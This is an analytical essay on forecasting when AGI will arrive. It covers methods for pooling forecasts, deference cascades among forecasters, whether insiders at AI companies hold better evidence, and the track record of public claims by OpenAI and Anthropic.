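Readers who can't work backwards to the evidence can still combine the forecasts. Suppose three forecasters give 70%, 30% and 5% for AGI within five years. The plain average is 35%. Another method is to convert the probabilities to odds, multiply them and take the cube root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

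∛(7/3 × 3/7 × 1/19) ≈ 0.375

Odds of 0.375 to 1 are a probability of 27%.

The plain average suits a reader who thinks one of the three has the right picture of AI progress but can't tell which. That reader gives each a one-in-three chance of being right, which makes the overall chance of AGI 35%. Ord suggests something similar for forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil made in 2023, saying one could do a lot worse than mixing them.

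The geometric mean is more consistent when new evidence arrives. Suppose all three forecasters see a result that is four times as likely if AGI is near. Their forecasts rise to 90%, 63% and 17%, which average 57%. But a reader who averaged the original forecasts first, getting 35%, and then updated would arrive at 68%. The geometric mean gives 60% in either order.

The geometric mean also gives extreme forecasts much more influence. If the third forecaster said 0.1% instead of 5%, the plain average would drop only to 33%, but the geometric mean would drop to 9%. Few people could defend the difference between 5% and 0.1% on a question like this, so letting the result depend on it seems risky.

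The two methods also produce ranges of different widths. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to the next five years, 15% to the ten years after that and 5% to anything later, while another gives 5%, 15% and 80%. A plain average keeps the middle period at the 15% both forecasters gave it. Taking the geometric mean for each period and rescaling the results to add up to 100% raises it to 27%. Ord argues that either camp could be right. The plain average fits this argument better because it keeps more of the probability where each camp puts it.

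Both methods of averaging can leave the estimate too close to the starting probability. If two people start at 20% and each finds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, each will report 50%, and so will either average. Someone with both pieces of evidence would reach 80%. But if the two had found the same evidence, 50% would be correct, and a reader who went to 80% would be counting it twice.

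### Who belongs in the pool

In the example with three forecasters, switching methods changes the answer by eight points, but dropping one forecaster can change it much more. Without the forecaster who said 5%, both methods give 50%. Without the one who said 70%, the plain average is 17.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 13%.

Kaj Sotala had cited the AI Impacts survey, in which the median date moved by decades depending on how the survey question was worded. In the discussion of Sotala's own question, Lukas Gloor dismissed the survey answers because he thought answers that change so much with the wording come from people who haven't thought about the question properly. Sotala replied that the researchers may know what AI still lacks without knowing how to turn that into a date.

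Gloor has a fair reason for giving the dates less weight. Christensen argues that a reason for discounting a peer has to be independent of the reasoning in dispute, because otherwise people could dismiss anyone who disagreed with them. Someone who decides that researchers can't understand AI because their dates are too late is relying on the disputed reasoning. Sensitivity to wording is an independent reason, since it would count equally against researchers who gave early dates. Each researcher answered only one version of the question, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the typical respondent would probably have answered very differently with the other wording.

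Sotala's reply is also convincing, and it suggests a different way to use the survey respondents. If most of them say that AI can't yet learn from experience on the job, a forecaster can add this to a list of gaps and separately estimate how long it will take to close, as Lifland does. The forecast would then draw on what the researchers know best and could leave out their unstable dates. But estimating how long a gap will take to close is hard even for Lifland, so there may be nobody whose dates deserve full weight.

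Specialists' answers are unstable too. In a few months, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need by two-thirds. He had a better reason than a change of wording, but a threshold that can change that much so quickly doesn't justify a narrow range.

Elga himself doubted that the equal weight view would make people give up their opinions on messy subjects. His example is abortion, where two opponents usually also disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so each has grounds for thinking the other less reliable and they don't count as peers. Timelines may be similar. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 often also disagree about whether language models understand anything, what benchmarks measure and how far a computer's skill at mathematics carries over to other work. Ord can reply that this makes it too easy to dismiss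 people, since anyone with a coherent worldview could then ignore everyone outside it. His case for a wide range also doesn't depend on both camps being equally likely to be right. A reader who thinks the other camp is half as likely to be right as their own should still give it a third of the weight.

That weight should change as evidence arrives. In November, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that AI was already dramatically speeding up progress at Anthropic (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Zvi recounts that Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Benchmark trends had also accelerated in ways Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance.

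These forecasters were reacting to much the same report, so their updates are far from independent. But good evidence can shift a wide range a long way. Ord gave transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. Someone who shared that view, and thought METR's results were four times as likely if transformative AI was that close as if it wasn't, would raise that chance to 50%.

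### Planning for several dates

Ord is mainly interested in what people should do while the date is so uncertain. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. The next term was the most likely, but someone who planned only for it would be unprepared if AI came sooner and would miss opportunities if it came later.

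*Broad Timelines* warns governments against two mistakes. The first is to pick whichever plausible date for AGI suits them. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider it credible that it won't. The second is to wait until the date becomes clear, by which time it will probably be too late for anything but crude emergency measures.

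Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that need five years or more, such as starting a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect, but with a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, it keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord also thinks longer projects should depend less on today's politics, companies and technology, since these could be very different by 2035.

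But the 80% depends on his own distribution. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. On those numbers, if a book loses its value once such AI exists, it keeps at most 35–65% of that value, and less if we include the chance that the AI arrives between 2028 and the book's fifth year.

One commenter replying to Ord accepts that people should have wide distributions over when AGI will arrive, but says most of them should still focus on short timelines because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem if AGI comes soon, so each person's work counts for more. In that case, the world will also have changed less, which makes planning easier, and the risk is probably higher. The commenter adds that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AGI comes late, which is less true the other way around.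 Another participant doubted that focusing on short timelines does so little harm, because AI companies also use the possibility that AGI is near to justify racing ahead.

A simple model shows how much this depends on the probabilities. Let p be the chance that AGI comes early, and suppose that work aimed at early arrival is useless if it comes late, and vice versa. Work on the early case is then the better choice only if its benefit when it pays off is more than

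(1 − p) ÷ p

times as large. With Ord's 1 in 5 chance for the next five years, the early work has to be more than four times as valuable. The commenter gives full automation of AI research about a 50% chance within five years, and at 50% the early work only has to be slightly better. If early work also helps when AGI comes late, as the commenter believes, the required advantage is smaller. So people can agree that the range should be wide and still plan very differently, because they disagree about how much probability belongs at the near end.

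Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) gives a tentative estimate of that advantage by comparing full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future will be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because a slower transition gives institutions time to respond. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

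According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would plausibly meet that standard. Donors probably would not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups that use AI, the note favours preparing for AGI more than ten years away.

In November Zvi argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Few individuals can prepare well for both possibilities. Ord proposes spreading the work across a community, with some people preparing for 2027 and others starting projects that will produce results only in the 2030s.

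## How many independent judgements lie behind the agreement

Pooling forecasts works best when the forecasters make different mistakes. In an October 2022 post on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, Sam Clarke warned that people forecasting AGI might mostly be making the same ones. In the post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who gave a timeline had studied the question themselves, and that the others had borrowed their dates. Clarke worried that listeners were treating each date as a separate judgement when all the knowledge might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

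People in that position become too sure of their dates, because each repetition feels like new evidence. Clarke also worried that groups of friends would drift towards similar dates for no good reason, and that people would choose the wrong people to follow because nobody asked them to explain their choice.

In 2018, more than a dozen people told a commenter on the post that AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. They believed this because many smart people they trusted did. The commenter asked a couple of those people, who had also picked it up from others, and traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions therefore amounted to at most one independent judgement. It was correct, as AI reached that level about a year later.

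### Whom forum users followed in 2022

Clarke ran a survey alongside the post, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could include themselves, meaning that they relied on their own independent impression.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra then worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Her long "bio anchors" report used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below the four. When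 Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the general picture stayed the same.

Some of these people relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke grouped them. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report were in one group, Yudkowsky and MIRI were in another, and Kokotajlo was in neither. The five leading names therefore amount to roughly three separate sources.

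The survey only partly fits Clarke's worry. More respondents than Clarke expected relied on their own view, and the less popular answers were more varied. But *Deference on AI timelines* suggests reasons the results may understate deference. Some of the people named less often probably deferred to the leading ones, and the survey didn't cover this. Respondents may also have claimed a view of their own because it is cool to have one. One respondent later suspected they had done this, when they really had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them.

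The survey was also open to anyone who saw the post, so its 91 respondents probably don't represent forum users in general, let alone everyone who forecasts AI. Clarke didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each name, and they had to decide for themselves how much study makes a borrowed view independent.

The answers are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate ChatGPT by a month. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, but forecasters have since said publicly whom they follow. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave January 2030 as his median date for AI that helps a company's researchers as much as if they worked ten times faster. He added that several colleagues held similar views. Cotra replied that her dates were now close to his. She also said that she deferred a lot to engineers at Redwood and METR, who had much more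 practical experience with the latest AI, so anyone still following Cotra was partly following Greenblatt.

Kokotajlo also deferred partly to Greenblatt when he set his August 2026 forecast, and Greenblatt had earlier moved towards views that Kokotajlo expressed in 2023. This is close to the "deference cycles" that one reader of Clarke's original post joked about finding. It may not be a true cycle, because Greenblatt could have been persuaded by Kokotajlo's arguments, which Clarke doesn't count as deference.

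Forecasters can also agree because of how they were chosen. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk forecast when AI could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2033. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, given them memos by leading members of that group to read, and then polled them. The complaint was about which risks the group prioritised, but the same process could also make their forecast dates more similar.

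### How a cascade forms

Two papers from 1992 describe how a whole group can come to agree because of a few people's evidence. Abhijit Banerjee wrote *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch wrote *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

A simplified version for timelines might assume that AGI is either near or far, with both equally likely at first. Each person has studied the question alone and reached an answer that is right two times in three, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. They take turns saying "near" or "far" in public, and each hears everyone who spoke earlier. If the evidence is exactly balanced, a person goes with their own study.

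The first person reports what their study showed. So does the second, because even if they disagree with the first, the two studies cancel out and the second person goes with their own. Now suppose both said "near". A third person whose study points to "far" has two studies against one, and sensibly says "near". The fourth person realises that the third would have said "near" whatever their study showed, so the third answer tells them nothing. They also face two studies against one and say "near", as does everyone after them. (If the first two people disagree, the third starts afresh.)

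After a hundred people have said "near", a listener still has evidence from only the first two studies. The odds that "near" is right are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so a group like this will settle on the wrong answer one time in five, however large it is. If 101 people had each written down what their own study showed and then taken a majority vote, the vote would have been wrong less than one time in 1,000. The cascade wastes nearly all of that work, although nobody has been careless or dishonest.

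Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes one more study pointing to "far", the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person whose own study points to "far" is then back to even odds and will say so.

Forecasters who state probabilities can avoid some of this. The third person in the example would have said 67% if their study pointed to "far" and 89% if it pointed to "near", and a listener who knew how they reached the number could work out which way the study had pointed. But people often hear only that someone "has short timelines", or hear a median without learning where it came from.

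### When the borrowed reason is secret

Usually a listener can spot a borrowed opinion by asking for reasons. If two people both point to METR's chart, the listener knows to count the chart once. But when someone says they can't share their reasons, the listener can't tell whether they ran an experiment or heard from a confident friend who wouldn't explain either.

Confidentiality often covers the source as well as the content. If one person tells five others a secret and asks them not to say where they heard it, a listener may later meet five people who each have a private reason and have no way to discover that it is the same one. The five may not realise this either.

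A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a private talk in 2018 given by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they thought openness would influence others. Anyone who left the talk with a shorter timeline could not have explained why or named the speakers. Several forecasts that looked independent could therefore easily have come from this one talk, though the recollection doesn't show that anyone changed their forecast.

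Secrecy also makes a cascade harder to break, because someone has to publish contrary evidence to break it. When Conjecture's staff asked readers not to name obstacles to AGI, the readers who complied withheld that kind of evidence.

### What ten opinions are worth

Suppose a reader gives AGI within five years a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then meets ten people who expect it by then. Each opinion on its own has a likelihood ratio of 2. If all ten people reached their views separately, the reader can multiply the ratios:

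2¹⁰ = 1,024

If all ten judgements are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 9, a probability of 99%. But if eight of the ten people took their view from the other two, only two likelihood ratios count, and the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

| Separate sources behind the ten opinions | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% |
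| 3 | 8 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99% |

The same ten people appear in every row. To tell how many of their opinions are independent, readers need to know where those opinions came from, and they can't find out when the evidence is withheld.

The 31% is based on the assumption that the eight followers' agreement adds no evidence, which may be too harsh. Some of them probably checked the argument before accepting it and would have rejected an obviously bad one. If each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of just 1.1, and they checked the argument independently, their combined ratio is about 2.1 and the chance rises to 49%.

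Most forecasters neither copy one another outright nor think in isolation. They read the same papers, use the same benchmarks and talk to the same people, so their errors partly overlap. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of fully independent forecasts that would be as informative as n overlapping ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate and that every pair overlaps to the same degree. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5,

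10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

so the ten carry about as much information as 1.8 independent forecasters. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from person to person but leaves the ones they share. If each forecaster is typically wrong by six years, the average of ten independent forecasts will be wrong by about two. At a correlation of 0.5 it will be wrong by about four and a half.

Asking more people hardly helps, because the effective number of independent forecasters can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand forecasters count as slightly less than two independent ones. One person who works from different evidence can add more than hundreds who share the same sources.

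The 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI forecasts, because AGI hasn't arrived and so the errors are unknown. In shorter-range forecasts, Cotra and Kokotajlo both underestimated how fast benchmark results would improve in 2024, which hints that their errors are correlated, but one shared error isn't enough to estimate how strongly.

### Reporting one's own view separately

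As a remedy, Clarke suggested that people say how they had reached their dates. Someone might say they had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but didn't know whether they believed all its assumptions. Someone else might say they just deferred to Cotra because she seemed to have thought about it most. Clarke also thought it fine to admit having no view and not knowing whom to follow.

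Suppose Chloe's own study puts the chance of AGI within five years at 20%, and Dan's puts it at 80%. Chloe hears Dan's figure, moves halfway towards it and reports 50%. Dan doesn't know she has moved, so he moves halfway towards her 50% and reports 65%. A third person averages the two reports and gets 57.5%, although the average of the two studies is 50%. Dan's study therefore gets five-eighths of the weight. If Chloe and Dan had also reported their independent impressions, the third person could have averaged those instead.

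Greenblatt's list of comments shows that he is the commenter on *Broad Timelines* who urged most people to focus on short timelines. In a footnote to that comment, he explained that he usually states probabilities "somewhat closer to my non-deference view" to avoid deference cascades. Readers can therefore treat his figures as mostly his own judgement, but can't assume that they already allow for sceptics' views.

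He added that he can't fully separate the two, because his views come from talking to many people. Clarke's readers raised the same difficulty. One of them argued that people often think a technical argument has persuaded them when they have really deferred to the person who made it. People may also hear only some of the arguments, since someone who believes in short timelines may not mention the best objections, or may not know them.

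Someone who doubts short timelines proposed on LessWrong a rough test of whether a person has thought the question through, which is whether they can hold an interesting conversation about it. People who have worked through the question can discuss examples under challenge and say what remains open or what would change their mind. By this test, the critic thought, many people with short timelines were repeating sentences that someone else once had good reason to write. Another user objected that it is normal to be persuaded by other people's arguments, and that most people do check whether those arguments seem right. Listeners can use the test unless the person has to withhold the details they would need to pass it.

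Even when people report their own impressions separately, their all-things-considered view is still the better guide for most decisions. But other people can't add that view to their own evidence without knowing what went into it.

### Shared evidence, and deference towards later dates

People can also agree because they have all seen the same evidence. During 2025, Greenblatt's median date for full automation of AI research moved about two years further into the future. He then raised his probability that it would happen by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. His post on the change, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), bases it on how well AI was performing. Kokotajlo's dates also moved later during 2025 and then earlier. Two people's forecasts would move together like this whether they were copying each other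 or watching the same models improve.

Evidence doesn't get stronger when more people rely on it. If ten people study METR's chart separately and agree about what it implies, their agreement is a good reason to think they have read it correctly. It is much weaker evidence that time horizons are a good guide to AGI, because if time horizons are a poor guide, all ten will be wrong together.

*AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, provides better evidence against simple copying. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years. Kokotajlo and Cotra were two of the people Clarke's respondents followed most, so their followers were not all borrowing the same date at that time.

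Even these forecasts were not entirely separate. Kokotajlo has recalled that he went through the spreadsheet behind Cotra's bio anchors report, replaced each number with one he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. Cotra's own median had been about 2050. The two dates come from the same model, so any mistake in its structure would affect both.

The report also shows that deference can make timelines longer. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, which turned out to be much too slow. Anyone who adopted her date inherited that mistake, and in 2022 forum users deferred to her more than to anyone else. By then her median was about 2040, still well beyond the dates she and many others now give.

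Some critics suspect that social pressure kept Cotra's original date late. When she moved it earlier in 2022, she attributed the change mostly to more thought and conversation rather than to new events, and one critic found it suspicious that she had moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Others reply that she had only one systematic study of recent algorithmic progress to work from, so she had little room to choose a more comfortable number.

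Deference can also lengthen timelines, because taking sceptical outsiders seriously would usually move a forecast later. A commenter on Clarke's post warned of "anti-deference", in which AI safety researchers hear a sceptic such as Gary Marcus and become even more confident that AGI is near. Greenblatt says that allowing for other people's views makes his distribution somewhat wider and his median later, but also raises his probability that AGI will come very soon.

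## Whether people inside AI companies know more

Many people who adopt someone else's short timeline get it from employees of AI companies. In 2024, Kaj Sotala kept hearing that people at the companies seemed to believe AGI was near. Their belief may rest on withheld evidence, since employees can't publish most of what they see at work.

Employees could know more than outsiders because they use new models early, know which experiments worked and what their company will try next, and may judge AI better from working on it every day. Using a model early mainly helps them forecast the next few months, but good judgement could also help them forecast 2030.

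Employees also differ in what they can see. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some have little more access to models than academics do. A claim that "people at OpenAI" expect AGI soon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which people.

### How early insiders see a model

OpenAI's mathematics announcements in 2026 allow a rough estimate of how long the company has a model before the public does. On 1 August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which gives results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said the results came from an internal version of Astra, its next major model, according to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) puts Astra's release in early September. On 8 September OpenAI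 announced that another internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That model was still not public on 29 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Outside testers get a smaller head start than people inside the companies. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May.

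| Model | Earliest known date | What the public waited for | Shortest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal version of Astra | Results published 1 August | Release in early September | About a month |
| Model behind the Navier–Stokes proof | Proof announced 8 September | Release, which had not happened by 29 November | 82 days |
| Early Claude Mythos Preview | METR's test in March | METR's public result on 8 May | 38 days |

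The figures for OpenAI are minimums, because its staff must have used each model before announcing what it had done. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, guessed in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that three to nine months typically pass between a capability first existing and a company announcing it. Announcing results before release has probably shortened that gap at OpenAI, but outsiders still have to wait for the model itself.

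If time horizons double every four months, insiders with a three-month lead use models with horizons about 1.7 times as long as those of public models. With a nine-month lead, the ratio is almost five. But outsiders can extend the trend by nine months too. Insiders learn only whether the next model is above or below the trend, and one model rarely changes a five-year forecast by much.

Insiders probably had shorter timelines than outsiders mostly because the two groups interpreted differently the evidence that both eventually saw. If early access explained the difference, outsiders would catch up once the models came out, presumably within a year, but the disagreement has lasted through several generations of released models. Forethought cites a chart in which the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five over a five-year period. That brought outsiders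 much closer to insiders, but far too slowly for a delay of a few months to explain the earlier gap.

### Knowing what worked and what failed

Unpublished research can be worth more than early access. In June 2025, for example, the mathematician Terence Tao said that problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, were too hard for AI to solve in real time. He thought that training an AI to write long proofs would require human graders, and that nobody could hire enough of them. A month later OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI appeared to have found a more general training method that avoided the obstacle. Prediction markets with slightly stricter conditions had put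 the chance of AI winning gold before the end of 2025 at less than 20%.

Suppose an OpenAI employee who knew about the method would have said 90% when the market probability was 20%. The private evidence would then have raised the odds from 1:4 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 36. The same knowledge would raise the odds of AGI within five years much less, because an AI could well win a mathematics contest even if AGI were decades away.

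Insiders also see the failures. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is about one family for every eleven problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. An OpenAI researcher who knows what those problems have in common might reasonably be less impressed than someone who has read only the successes.

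### Anthropic's measures of its own research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so a change in how the models rate the work could account for part of the rise.

That month Anthropic also published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time that research used to take, and that the steps have to happen one after another. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, and research would go only

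1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The AI Futures Project's later estimate from METR's investigation, that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, is also below a doubling. To get from 1.35 to 1.7, people would have to do their 74% about 1.26 times as fast, which seems plausible if they use Claude for that work too.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, from September 2026, Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for tasks of two to four hours, because OpenAI has since reported a doubled success rate. But Naam used the company's own figures to question claims of rapid acceleration. An employee who hears about impressive new results every day may find it harder to notice a flat average than an outsider analyzing the figures.

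Companies sometimes publish their plans as well. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic also told investors that near-future models could substantially automate AI development.

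The warning is weaker evidence than the plan. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, an expert on listings told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Leaving one out can expose them to lawsuits, so they have reason to mention even unlikely ones. Readers can now learn from the plan what Anthropic is working towards without knowing anyone at the company, but they still can't see the internal results that would show how close it is.

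### Private claims that became public

Most people can't check an insider's claim when they hear it, but they can see whether similar claims were true once the evidence came out. OpenAI's claims about mathematics are several recent examples.

In February a group of mathematicians published First Proof, ten research problems from their own work whose solutions had never appeared online. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. OpenAI claimed six likely solutions and then withdrew one of those claims, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

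Mathematicians also found errors in the October manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 in less than a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and later corrected others. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

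Mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes several who had learned little from its 166 pages. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean version did not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs.

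OpenAI's claim with the least public evidence has fared worst. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private for about a month while they checked it, so nobody outside the committee could confirm or refute the claim during that time. After they released it, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, disputed the claim that it solved half of the official prize problem. He also objected that a section OpenAI had described as completing the Standard Model of particle physics lacked the Higgs field, an essential part of that model. Woit is a harsh critic and had only looked through the material, so others may judge it more kindly.

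Most of OpenAI's private claims in mathematics have held up, though with some exaggeration. That record should raise an outsider's trust in the company's next mathematical claim, but it should do much less for a claim about when AGI will arrive, because no computer can check that.

Outsiders also can't confirm how much of the work the model did alone, which matters more for timelines than whether a theorem is true. OpenAI has said that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

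### The record of insider forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made enough dated forecasts to allow a partial check. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that within two or three years AI could seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. That was roughly right, although people still disagree about how much such a conversation proves. In early 2025, he forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027.

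As of early December 2026, AGI has not arrived. Anthropic told investors in October that its near-future models could substantially automate AI development, which implies that its current ones don't. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from 3 December, suggests that talk of AGI may be premature. But Amodei's predicted range extends through 2027, and because he said "possibly", he could claim his prediction was reasonable even if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

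A more useful check is whether Amodei's date keeps moving. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that a country of geniuses was likely if AI's scaling laws, which relate computing power to ability, held for another year or two. This moved the end of his range from the end of 2027 to about the middle of 2028, a delay of six months over some sixteen months. One critic compares AI executives to Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that self-driving cars were about a year away. Musk's date never got closer because it moved by a year every year, while Amodei's has moved less than half as fast, and he went from "possibly" to "likely".

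| Date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Amodei: AI that seems well educated in an hour's conversation, in two or three years | Roughly met |
| Early 2025 | Amodei: "country of geniuses", possibly by 2026 or 2027 | Not met, with a year left |
| March 2025 | Jack Clark of Anthropic: powerful AI perhaps in late 2026 or 2027 | Not met, with a year left |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo: a good chance of AGI before the decade is out | Open |
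| Spring 2025 | Anthropic, as reported: $34.5 billion of revenue in 2027 | Already running at about $67 billion a year |
| June 2026 | Amodei: "country of geniuses" likely after a year or two of further scaling | Open |

Anthropic's revenue forecast was much too low. In 2025 a sceptic used it as evidence against short timelines, reasoning that a company about to build AGI should expect to earn far more. Anthropic then took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Zvi's figures. Its leaders had underestimated their revenue while forecasting a "country of geniuses", so they weren't exaggerating everything. The high revenue removes the sceptic's objection, though it doesn't show that AGI is near.

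Outside experts have also made mistakes, mostly by underestimating AI, as Tao and the prediction markets did in 2025. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs by about 2025, when it probably already could. These errors suggest that insiders have been better at predicting what AI will soon be able to do. They are weaker evidence that insiders know when AGI will arrive, since nearly all the forecasts that mention AGI are still unresolved.

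### Who joins, and what they have to gain

A company can be full of people with short timelines even if none of them has learned anything there. As an invented example, suppose 20% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and that those who do are four times as likely to join a leading AI company. The share of believers among the recruits is then

(0.2 × 4) ÷ (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 50%

before they have seen a single private result.

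In 2007, seven years before he started at Baidu's AI laboratory, Amodei told a friend that the Singularity, the point at which AI becomes superintelligent, would arrive by 2040. The New York Times reported this, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. His early prediction makes it less likely that he invented his short timeline to raise money, but also less likely that private evidence gave him the idea. His date has since moved more than a decade earlier, and some of that change may come from what he saw at work.

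The financial incentive is now very large. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. In a video for investors, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease would be relics of the past in less than a decade, a claim investors won't be able to check for years.

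Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic listed its chief executive's reputation among the risks to its business. If his predictions kept missing their dates, shareholders could lose money, so he has a reason to be careful about forecasts that people can soon check.

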